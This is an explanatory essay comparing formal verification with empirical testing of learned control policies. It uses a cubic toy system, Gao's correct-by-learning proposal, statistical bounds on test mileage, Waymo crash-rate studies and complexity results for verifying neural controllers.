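# Formal verification and empirical testing of learned control policies: the case for building the proof along with the controller

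## What is being proposed, and what do testing and proving a controller mean?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches a boiler, while an autopilot reads attitude and airspeed and moves the control surfaces many times a second. Engineers traditionally worked out the rule for choosing commands by hand, from the equations of motion. A learned control policy, or learned controller, gets its rule from training. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the measured state of the system to an action. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its actions score well on data or in simulation. Researchers have trained such policies to fly a drone through acrobatics and to make a legged robot move like an animal.

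Before anyone puts a learned control policy into an aircraft or a car, someone has to explain why it is safe. Empirical testing means running the system, in a simulator or in the field, and watching what happens. Formal verification means writing a mathematical model of the system and a specification (a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid), then having an algorithm check a proof that the model meets the specification in every case covered. So far, most learned controllers have been tested but not formally verified.

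Some researchers think this is not good enough, and that adding a proof after the network is trained is too late. They want training to produce the controller and its proof together. Sicun Gao, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, made this case in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, a short talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems conference (HCSS). HCSS's *Program Agenda* lists the talk for Monday 16 May, in 2022 going by the conference's call for presentations (HCSS, 2022).

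### A system small enough to check by hand

A controller's command changes the state of the machine, the new state produces a new measurement, and the controller uses that measurement to choose its next command. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. Safety is a property of the loop rather than of the network, because the same policy can be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in a heavier one. Reasoning about the loop therefore requires a dynamics model, which is a set of equations or a simulator that describes how the state changes under each action.

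Let the state be a single number x, with dynamics x' = x³ + u, where x' is the rate of change of x and u is the action. With u = 0 the cubic term drives any nonzero x away from zero, and faster the further it has gone. The policy u = −kx pulls back in proportion to the distance, and its job is to keep x bounded. (A neural network would have thousands of weights where this policy has one, k, but one is enough to see the trouble.) The closed loop is

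x' = x³ − kx = x(x² − k).

With k = 1 the bracket is negative when |x| is below 1, so x moves towards zero. Above 1 the bracket is positive and x runs away. The equation even has an exact solution:

1/x(t)² = 1 + (1/x(0)² − 1)·e²ᵗ.

If x starts below 1, the right-hand side grows without limit, so x settles at zero. If x starts above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero in finite time, so x becomes infinite; from x(0) = 1.1, this takes 0.88 time units. If x starts at exactly 1, the push and the pull cancel and x stays there, but the slightest disturbance would upset this balance.

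The two properties that matter most are safety and stability. Gao's slides define safety to mean that for every start in the allowed initial set, and for every time, the state reached is safe. Stability concerns a target state, here zero. It requires that for any tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that runs starting within δ of the target always stay within ε of it. Asymptotic stability also requires those runs to converge to the target. With k = 1, the loop is asymptotically stable at zero, and every start with |x| below 1 belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starts from which runs stay in the set and converge to zero.

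Whether the loop is safe depends on the specification. If the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2, the loop is safe for the initial set |x| ≤ 0.9. With the same controller and equation, it is unsafe for the initial set |x| ≤ 1.01, because some starts with 0.9 < |x| ≤ 1.01 reach the unsafe set.

### What a test, a falsification and a proof establish

A test runs the loop from one starting state for a finite time. In a run from 0.5 for ten time units, x drops below 0.0001. This shows that the state stayed in bounds from that start for that long. Concluding that a start at 0.51 would do the same, or that the eleventh time unit would look like the tenth, requires a belief about the system that does not come from the run. That belief is often very reasonable. But from a start at 1.001, the state is at 1.007 after one time unit and 1.06 after two, so a tester who stops there records a pass. The state enters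 the unsafe set just before three time units and is infinite at 3.1.

Falsification is a form of testing in which a program scores each run by how near it came to the unsafe set, then moves towards starts that score worse. In this loop a run from below 1 always shrinks, so its worst point is its start, and the search moves up towards 1, passes it, and finds a run that escapes. That run refutes the claim that all starts up to 1.01 are safe. If the search had found nothing, the claim would still be open, with some evidence in its favour depending on how good the search was. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the technique as verification turned into optimisation. They recommend it because no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching will reach a given state, even when the motion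 is linear, so engineers must either find easier classes of problem or accept incomplete methods. They also argue that systematically generated tests raise the level of assurance without proving anything, and that the failures can be used in training.

A proof covers every starting state and all future time without simulating any runs. For the initial set |x| ≤ 0.9, it only requires evaluating the rate of change at two points. At x = 0.9 the rate is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171, and at x = −0.9 it is +0.171. A run at either edge therefore moves inward, and a run that starts inside cannot leave without crossing an edge, so no run ever leaves. The check is easy here because an interval has only two edge points. With two state variables the edge is a curve, and with twelve it is an eleven-dimensional surface. The check must then hold at every point on that curve or surface.

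A proof also applies only to the models and property it was given. Seshia and colleagues list three inputs to any verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses this as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the object under verification, P is the property, and E is the environment, which for a control system is the model that closes the loop. Writing E down makes the assumptions explicit but does not make them true. If the real cubic term were 1.5x³, the dividing line would move from 1 to about 0.82 and a run from 0.9 would escape, although the proof would still be valid for the original equation.

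### Gao's argument

Gao argues that neural networks memorise well because inputs pass through activation patterns (which units switch on for which input) that leave enough freedom to fit any output. For the same reason, he says, we should never expect them to generalise easily. In the small system, a network trained on starting points up to 0.8 could match −x to three decimals in that range and still output something quite different at 0.95.

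This argument is thin on its own. Because a learned controller can fit anything, a good fit on the training data is poor evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. But we need measurements to establish whether trained controllers misbehave elsewhere, and how often.

The next step in the argument seems stronger. The person who chose u = −x can explain that it works because the linear pull is stronger than the cubic push while x² is below 1, but someone who trained a network has no such explanation, because an optimiser picked the weights. As Gao puts it, designers of learned controllers can no longer say "because I just know". The proof has to replace the designer's understanding, though the slides don't cover how well that understanding worked for hand-made controllers.

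From this he draws three demands. There must be more simulation and sampling, including from high-fidelity simulators that the algorithm can query but not inspect. Optimisation must scale, since it will "take care of the details of design" while people state what they want, and he expects learning to become something like part of a compiler. There is also more demand for certification, meaning proofs. He adds that analytic methods remain important and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is not the only way. He also distinguishes "neural", a way of representing functions, from "learning", a way of finding them, so an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

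A single formula on the slides holds most of the programme:

∃V ∃g ∀x Φ(V, g, x).

Here g is the control law and V is a certificate, a function of the state whose pointwise properties imply safety or stability. Φ denotes those properties, which depend on the dynamics. The task is to find a V and a g such that the conditions hold at every state x. Optimisation handles the search ("there exist") and certification the check at every state ("for all"). Gao wants V to be a neural network too, since nonlinear dynamics under a neural policy are unlikely to have a simple certificate. This formulation also suggests why he expects formal methods, control theory and machine learning to converge, because control theory supplies the conditions Φ, machine learning searches for V and g, and formal methods check the conditions at every x.

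The abstract describes two shifts, the first of which is from verifying a finished controller to synthesis, where the algorithm constructs the controller together with its proof (correct by construction). Suppose the specification allows starts up to 1.5. Verification of a finished controller with k = 1 fails and may produce an escaping run, but the engineer has little else to guide retraining. Synthesis leaves k open. The pull is strong enough at 1.5 whenever k exceeds 2.25, so the procedure can return k = 3 along with the check that the edge moves inward (3.375 − 4.5 = −1.125). Unlike a verifier, which must work with a fixed g, the synthesiser can pick a g that is easy to prove things about. However, synthesis will reject a good controller if it cannot find a certificate for it.

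The other shift is from all-or-nothing guarantees to quantified risk. For starts up to 1.01 and k = 1, the all-or-nothing result is "unsafe", while a quantified result is that a start drawn uniformly from that range has about a 1 per cent probability of escaping. The probability is more useful to someone deciding whether to operate the machine, but it holds only for uniformly drawn starts, and the situations a machine encounters in use are not uniformly distributed.

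These two shifts are harder to reconcile than the abstract suggests. Synthesis is meant to produce a proof, whereas risk quantification starts from the view that for many real systems the most one can get is a number describing the risk. The slides use "certification" for both. In one project, a solver checks the conditions over a whole region of states. In later ones, the check relies on samples, which gives a different kind of guarantee. When someone in this literature calls a controller "certified", it is worth checking which kind they mean.

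### Two meanings of "inductive"

In his slides, Gao calls "inductive correct-by-construction methods" the key, and his abstract mentions both inductive proof and inductive synthesis. "Inductive" has nearly opposite meanings in those two phrases.

An inductive proof uses mathematical induction over time: if a property holds at the start and every step preserves it, it always holds. Continuous motion has no next step, so the rule has to be restated. *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* (2019) presents *differential induction*, in which a formula stays true if it is true initially and the dynamics preserve it. The check at ±0.9 was an argument of this kind. Most control software, however, runs in steps. It sets u, holds it constant while x evolves, and then sets u again. For such loops, *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) uses a loop invariant, a property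 that each pass through the loop preserves, so if it holds at the start, it holds after any number of passes.

A property can be true even though a direct proof by induction fails. Every run from |x| ≤ 0.9 satisfies |x| < 2 for all time, but induction on |x| < 2 fails because the state x = 1.5 also satisfies it, and the dynamics carry that state outward past the bound. The prover has to find the stronger statement |x| ≤ 0.9, which implies |x| < 2 and which the dynamics preserve. *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* discusses a related difficulty, in which a safety property of a skydiver's speed is invariant but not inductive, and the remedy is to add a variable used only in the proof. Most of the effort usually goes into finding the right strengthening, which Gao would like a network to learn.

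Inductive synthesis uses induction in the philosopher's sense of generalising from examples. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, contrast it with deductive synthesis, which builds a program by proving a theorem. Inductive synthesis looks for a program that matches a set of input-output examples, which at a high level is machine learning. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) calls the result a hypothesis, and confidence in it on unseen cases is probabilistic. Inductive synthesis therefore lacks the guarantee that induction over time provides, and its result is a guess with the same logical standing as the conclusion a tester draws from a hundred good runs.

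The proposal combines testing and proving by having the learner guess at the proof. Suppose a learner tests x = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with k = 1, sees the state move inward each time, and guesses that runs starting in the interval up to 1.2 stay there. A checker evaluates the edge and gets 1.728 − 1.2 = +0.528, which means the state moves outward there. The learner receives 1.2 as a counterexample and either shrinks the interval or raises k. Once a guess passes, it doesn't matter how the learner arrived at it, because the check covers all states.

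Jha and Seshia call the general scheme formal inductive synthesis and distinguish it from ordinary machine learning in two ways. The result must satisfy a formal specification, whereas machine learning usually tolerates some error in exchange for a low average loss. The oracle, which answers the learner's queries, is also designed rather than given with the problem. Alessandro Abate of Oxford uses "inductive" in a third sense. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), he takes it to mean cyclic and repetitive, referring to the back-and-forth between learner and verifier. He admits that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but reports that it works on a surprising range of problems.

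### Allies, and one large reservation

Abate's programme is much like Gao's. His "neural proofs" consist of a proof rule, which states what a certificate must satisfy, and a network trained to satisfy it. His methods can produce the controller at the same time. He sees an acute need for solutions that scale. Zikelic (2025) describes the approach as a combination of machine learning and formal methods in which the certificate is a locally checkable witness of correctness. He also notes that much of the work with classical certificates assumes deterministic systems, with no random disturbance. In a talk abstract, Chuchu Fan of MIT criticized learning-based methods because they can be "extremely brittle in practice" and are not designed to be verifiable. Fan (2022) also proposes combining machine learning with formal methods to address these problems. Topcu (2022) argues in *Plenary talk 1 for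 DCL Student Symposium 2022* that the boundaries between disciplines delay progress and may even obstruct it.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of researchers suggests, because they all work at the intersection of formal methods and control and are describing a research agenda they share. Gao and Fan have also written a survey of learned certificates together.

Seshia and colleagues also want to build the proof along with the controller, but they doubt that this is always possible. They set out five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, building computational engines that scale, and designing systems correct by construction, which they call perhaps the toughest. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like, so they propose writing the specification for the whole system instead of the vision network, for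 example by requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object. They are much less hopeful about modelling the environment. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and verification with a model loose enough to include everything other drivers might do will produce so many spurious failures that it is useless. They conclude that in many settings, including autonomous driving, correct-by-construction design will be "difficult, if not impossible", and that designers should combine whatever they can prove in advance with monitoring and a verified backup controller at run time.

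Gao concedes some of this in his own list of open questions. He asks how neural controllers can carry over from simulation to reality, how certification can reach higher dimensions and eventually raw camera input, how to learn from real-world data alone, and how to build a reliable end-to-end system around the controller. In a later seminar, recorded in HKUST's *Towards Rigorous Use of Neural Networks in Nonlinear Control* (2023), he maintained that strong properties of highly nonlinear systems under neural policies can still be proved, as long as one takes a numerical and statistical view of proof.

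Put together, the case for building the proof along with the controller rests on a chain of claims, and they are not equally secure:

1. Testing misses failures of learned controllers that matter in practice, and not only in principle. The logic is beyond dispute (finitely many runs do not cover infinitely many starts), but the size of the gap is an empirical question.
2. Proving things about a finished network is harder, or more often fruitless, than training the network and its certificate together.
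3. The search for V and g succeeds on systems that somebody would want to build, with more than a handful of state variables.
4. The check over all states keeps up with the search. A learner that produces certificates nobody can check has produced hypotheses.
5. Where no equations exist and the algorithm can only query a simulator, sampling still yields a guarantee that deserves the name.
6. What holds of the model holds, near enough, of the machine.
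7. Lack of proof is what holds autonomous systems back. The summary of Gao's National Science Foundation award, in CPS-VO's *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Autonomy*, calls the lack of formal assurance "the key bottleneck" to wider deployment. That is a claim about companies and regulators, and it competes with duller explanations such as cost, liability and perception systems that do not yet see well enough.

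## How much can testing show about a learned controller?

Suppose an engineer runs n independent trials of a controller and it passes all of them. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. That shrinks quickly as n grows, so a long clean record is evidence against a high failure rate. To see how much evidence, pick a small number α, usually 0.05, and ask how large n must be before a controller with failure rate p would have a clean record with probability at most α:

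(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

The last step works because −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. With α = 0.05 the numerator is 3.0, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Confidence here means that if a controller's failure rate is p or worse, a tester who always follows this rule will accept it at most 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the controller being tested is good, which also depends on how common bad controllers are among those tested.

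In the system from the previous section, x' = x³ − kx with k = 1, about 1 per cent (0.01/1.01) of starts drawn uniformly from |x| ≤ 1.01 diverge. The probability that a hundred tests all pass is therefore 0.9901¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires 302 tests.

Even this assumes that every run lasts long enough for the failure to happen. If the engineer stops each run after two time units, only runs that start beyond about 1.007 reach the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2 in that time. The apparent failure rate, which counts only failures within those two time units, is then 0.3 per cent, and a hundred tests all pass with probability 0.74.

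### How far would a car have to drive?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, applied the bound to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, 3/p comes to 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same arithmetic, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

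A clean record is also the cheapest thing to ask for. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles for two harder questions and for more frequent kinds of harm:

| What the driving should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
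| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human one (95 per cent confidence, 80 per cent power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Power" is the probability that the test detects the improvement if it is real. For an improvement of 5 per cent instead of 20, the last figure in the deaths column rises to 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994. At the time of the report, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. The report concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars to the public.

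Ten years later, Google's project had grown into Waymo, a company that had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo had earlier reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the total must have passed 275 million in early July. Most of these miles were driven in public service, though, so they don't refute the claim about proving safety before release.

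Waymo's 271 million miles also do not meet the bound's condition of zero deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers the mileage still too small for a statistically significant result, so the lack of a separate figure does not mean there were no deaths. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Based on the published percentages, that is about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82 per cent.

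The company made these comparisons itself, but its method has been peer reviewed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

The newest independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Federal rules made the operators of driverless cars report every scrape, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the incident narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents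 across all companies, 22 per cent met that test. Waymo's cars in driverless operation accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and misjudged scrapes seem unlikely to explain a threefold difference. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

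Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in those 50 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same record. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 involvements, and the probability of none is e^(−1.1). With p set to the same rate, 3/p is about 136 million miles, half of RAND's figure, partly because this rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo has now driven twice that far, so a published comparison of fatal involvements would already be informative, whatever the result.

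Waymo is also the only company for which anyone can do this. Other operators publish few or no mileage figures, which are needed to calculate a rate.

### Looking where failures are likely

Most of the cases in random testing were never going to fail. In the small system, 90 per cent of the starts have |x| below 0.91, so a tester who suspects that failures lie near the edge would want to take more than 10 per cent of the tests from outside that range.

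Importance sampling lets the tester act on that suspicion and still get an honest rate. Instead of the real distribution of starts, with density p(x), the tester draws from a chosen distribution with density q(x), and corrects each result by the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). With Cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Cᵢ.

Suppose half of the tests start in the outer band, with |x| between 0.91 and 1.01. That band holds 9.9 per cent of the real starts, so each test in it gets the weight 0.099/0.5 = 0.198. One start in ten from the band diverges, so the chance of failure per test is 5 per cent, five times what it was when tests were drawn from the real starts. The expected estimate is 0.05 × 0.198 = 0.0099, which equals the true rate. The probability that a hundred tests all pass falls from 0.37 to 0.006.

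The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every failing start some chance of being tested, but a bad guess about where the failures are can make it useless in practice. If the tester believes the edge is harmless and sends only one test in a thousand there, a failure turns up once in ten thousand tests and has a weight of 99. With a hundred tests per campaign, the estimated failure rate will be zero in 99 campaigns out of a hundred.

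So testing depends on knowing roughly where the failures are, but a good controller produces hardly any to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind paper, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) met this problem in two simulated tasks. In one, a network drove a car round randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a network kept a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom standing, and a fall counted as a failure. The typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training had taken about 300,000 episodes, so an evaluation of the same length would produce about three falls, far too few to train a program to recognise dangerous starts.

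Their remedy was to use the agent's training records. Early in training the agent falls often, presumably from starting conditions that will still be the hardest ones later. The team trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and how far training had got, then used it to estimate the finished agent's risk. To find a failure, their search draws many ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. The search draws only from the distribution the agent trained on, so the failures it finds occur under familiar conditions.

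The search needed 5 episodes to find a crash for the driving agents, while random testing needed about 1,000. For the humanoid, the search needed 33 episodes and random testing needed 110,000. These figures are medians over five trained agents for each task, and the median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Random testing of the humanoid took 77 hours, while the search took a tenth of an hour, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused falls during training, often did well too, but it found no falls for one of the five humanoids because that agent had learned to handle those starts.

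Estimating a failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the search must reach every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the rate, drawing starts in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, which minimises the variance when the same start can end in success or failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

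The case for proofs starts from the claim that testing misses failures that matter. Random testing did miss them in this experiment, in networks that had trained successfully by the usual standards. However, a better-designed test found them in minutes, without any equations. The experiment is therefore a much better argument against naive testing than against testing in general.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, which is hard to check in advance. If training removes the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, the predictor will steer the tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. The suggested safeguard is to run random tests alongside and trust their estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but the random tests won't find very rare failures.

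So far the adversary has chosen only the starting state. In adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed on simulated encounters between aircraft, it also chooses the disturbances at every step of the run, such as gusts, sensor errors or the moves of other vehicles. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary by rewarding it for causing a failure and penalizing each improbable choice. With a disturbance w, the small system becomes x' = x³ − x + w. A run that starts at 0.9 is safe without the disturbance, and random gusts mostly cancel out. But a steady push slightly above 0.171 overcomes the inward pull at 0.9, and the pull weakens as x approaches 1, so the same push carries the state past 1 and the run escapes. Because improbable gusts are penalized, the adversary will look for the most likely sequence that causes an escape, and an engineer can then judge whether such weather occurs.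 The method finds failures to fix but does not estimate how often they occur.

### When only a few dozen runs are affordable

Each run of a robot arm on a laboratory bench takes minutes and someone has to put the objects back, so testers are tempted to stop after 20 or 50 runs. Even if every run succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 14 per cent after 20 runs and 5.8 per cent after 50.

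Comparing two policies is harder. Telling a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time takes about 200 runs of each, with the usual 5 per cent error rate and 80 per cent power. Uesato and colleagues studied a case where failures were rarer, trying to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. The guided estimator picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

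One way to get more from a limited number of test runs is to stop as soon as the result is clear. But experimenters who check for a significant difference after every run, and keep going until they see one, will eventually find one even between two identical policies. A sequential test avoids this by requiring a much larger difference at the early checks, which keeps the total chance of declaring a false winner at 5 per cent.

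Another way to estimate the failure rate is to do most of the runs in a simulator and use the real robot to correct the result. Testers run the policy many times in simulation, repeat some of those runs on the robot from matching starts, and add the average difference, real minus simulated, to the simulated failure rate. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, but the method saves real runs only if the difference varies less than the real outcomes do. If the real failure rate is 10 per cent, a single real run has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If simulator and robot disagree on 5 per cent of the matched runs, the difference has a variance of about 0.05, and the same precision takes a little over half as many real runs. If they disagree on 10 per cent, the variance is about 0.10 and the method saves no real runs.

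### What testing can do that a proof can't

The number of clean runs needed, ln(1/α)/p, does not depend on the system. It is the same for a system with one state variable, the humanoid with its 21 joints, or a car that steers from camera images. A proof, by contrast, gets harder with every dimension. About 3,000 clean runs are enough to find out whether a controller fails more than once in a thousand runs, whatever is inside it.

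Testing also doesn't require a mathematical model of the environment. Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could list the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, which a proof would need in order to model it. Waymo's cars drove in that traffic with their actual sensors and brakes, among pedestrians, so their crash rate includes the effects of any interactions between perception, planning and control. A proof about the controller alone would leave out most of these factors.

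Road testing produces a rate, which a regulator or an insurer can use. People want to know results like "a third as many police-reportable crashes as human drivers," and such a result can show that a controller is better than the alternative even if it is imperfect. Road testing has worked for crashes and injuries, which are common enough to count.

### What a clean record takes for granted

A failure rate depends on the distribution of conditions it is measured under. If the small system mostly starts with |x| between 0.95 and 1.01 in service, the same controller fails 17 per cent of the time, although the tests accurately measured 1 per cent under different starting conditions.

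Waymo's record has this limit because both the company's comparison and the IIHS one cover surface streets but not freeways. In November 2026 California barred the driverless cars from its freeways, as the Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Three of them had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the company's recall filing lists eleven closed-lane incidents since the start of October, none of which caused a collision or an injury. These incidents don't contradict the good figures for city streets, because those figures never covered closed freeway lanes.

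The bound also assumes that trials are independent. The three cars in one construction zone do not meet this assumption, because they run the same software and encounter the same cones. A thousand miles on a thousand different roads give more evidence about a fleet than a thousand miles on one road, though both add the same amount to the total mileage.

Retraining causes a different problem, because a network with new weights is, strictly, a new controller that has had no trials. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to freeze its software for about 69 weeks to collect 275 million miles on a single version, and no developer would do that while it knew of faults to fix. AutoSpies describes a second recall, over a car that stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and drove on into a collision. Waymo sent out the correction between mid-September and early November,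 so the cars on the road afterwards were no longer running the software that had produced the record to June.

Waymo pools data from all its releases and argues that this is normal in vehicle safety research, where analysts group several manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. It relies on a separate review to decide whether each new release is ready. Pooling is reasonable if the releases are similar, and there is some evidence that they are. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies put the reduction in crashes at 64 and 55 per cent, close to their own 68. But this is mainly evidence about how carefully a company develops its software. Applying it to next month's release requires trusting the company's process, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for new locations or other companies.

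Simulation avoids the wait, since a new version can drive millions of virtual miles overnight. But it measures the failure rate of the simulated system, which may differ from that of the real one. If a tester simulates x³ − x while the real system follows 1.5x³ − x, the failure rate for starts up to 1.01 is 1 per cent in simulation and 19 per cent in reality. More simulated runs make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise but do not reduce this error.

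## What happens when a finished controller is verified afterwards?

An engineer who wants a proof for a trained controller can run a verification tool on the network without changing it. Most of these tools use reachability analysis. They compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from the allowed starting states within a given time, then check whether that set contains any unsafe states. If it doesn't, every run from those starting states is safe for that length of time.

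### Following a set of states through the loop

The tool begins with the set of allowed starting states. It passes this set through the controller to get a set of possible actions, then passes states and actions together through the dynamics model to get the set of possible next states. It repeats this for as many control steps as the specification covers.

In the small system, suppose the controller u = −x measures the state every 0.1 time units and holds its action in between. If a straight line approximates the motion over each period, the next state is

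x + 0.1·(x³ + u).

A sound tool would also bound the error of the straight line. For starts between 0.8 and 0.9, the actions lie between −0.9 and −0.8. The highest x with the weakest pull gives the highest next state, 0.9 + 0.1·(0.729 − 0.8) = 0.893. The lowest x with the strongest pull gives the lowest, 0.8 + 0.1·(0.512 − 0.9) = 0.761.

No run does this, because a run at 0.9 gets the action −0.9 and lands at 0.883. The calculation lost the link between state and action, so it paired the state 0.9 with the action for 0.8. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. That is sound, but the next step treats the extra states as real and adds more of its own:

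| Control step | Computed set | States that runs really reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.19 to 1.07 | 0.48 to 0.66 |
| 14 | −0.51 to 2.71 | 0.31 to 0.47 |

After fourteen steps the computed set overlaps the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2, although every real run is below 0.5 and falling. The tool can't report "unsafe", because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run reaches, so it reports "unknown". Splitting the starting interval into ten pieces and following each one separately keeps all ten sets below 1 at step 14. But near zero each computed set widens by about 10 per cent per step while the real set narrows by about 10 per cent, so splitting only delays the failure.

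The better remedy is to keep the link between state and action. Here the tool could substitute u = −x before computing anything, and the error would disappear. A neural network has no such short formula. Most networks in this literature are built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, y), where y is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. An exact method cuts the set wherever some y changes sign, and each unit can double the number of pieces. A faster method replaces the ReLU's bent line with a triangle around it. If y lies between −1 and 1, the tool allows any output between max(0, y) and (y + 1)/2. At y = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5.

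*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) surveys both exact and approximate methods. The running time of exact analysis grows exponentially, and the approximate methods handle only small input sets because their error becomes very large on bigger ones.

### Checking the network alone

Much of the research on verifying neural networks leaves out the dynamics and checks only whether inputs from one set always give outputs in another. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One well-known property requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that meeting this requirement doesn't show that the aircraft miss each other. That also depends on how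 the unmanned aircraft responds to the command and on what the network commands a second later.

The small system has the same gap. A verifier could prove that the controller u = −x pushes towards zero for every x, but runs that start above 1 still escape.

Even the easier question, reachability, is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired an earlier proof of this in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output. Once the verifier fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the check is quick, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of units. One ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

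Sälzer and Lange proved hardness by building networks that encode logic puzzles. One component computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so requiring a zero restricts the input to values representing "false" or "true". Other components compute "and", "or" and "not". The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Practical networks are rarely this contrived, and Tran and Xiang cite a tool that has analysed image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters.

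*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every closed loop with a neural controller, whether it ever reaches a bad state. This holds even with a single starting state, a network of six hidden layers, and a plant that only copies the network's action into the next state. In the proof, the state holds a program's current line number and two counters. At each step the network carries out one instruction, which adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Programs of this kind can perform any computation, and the loop reaches the bad state exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

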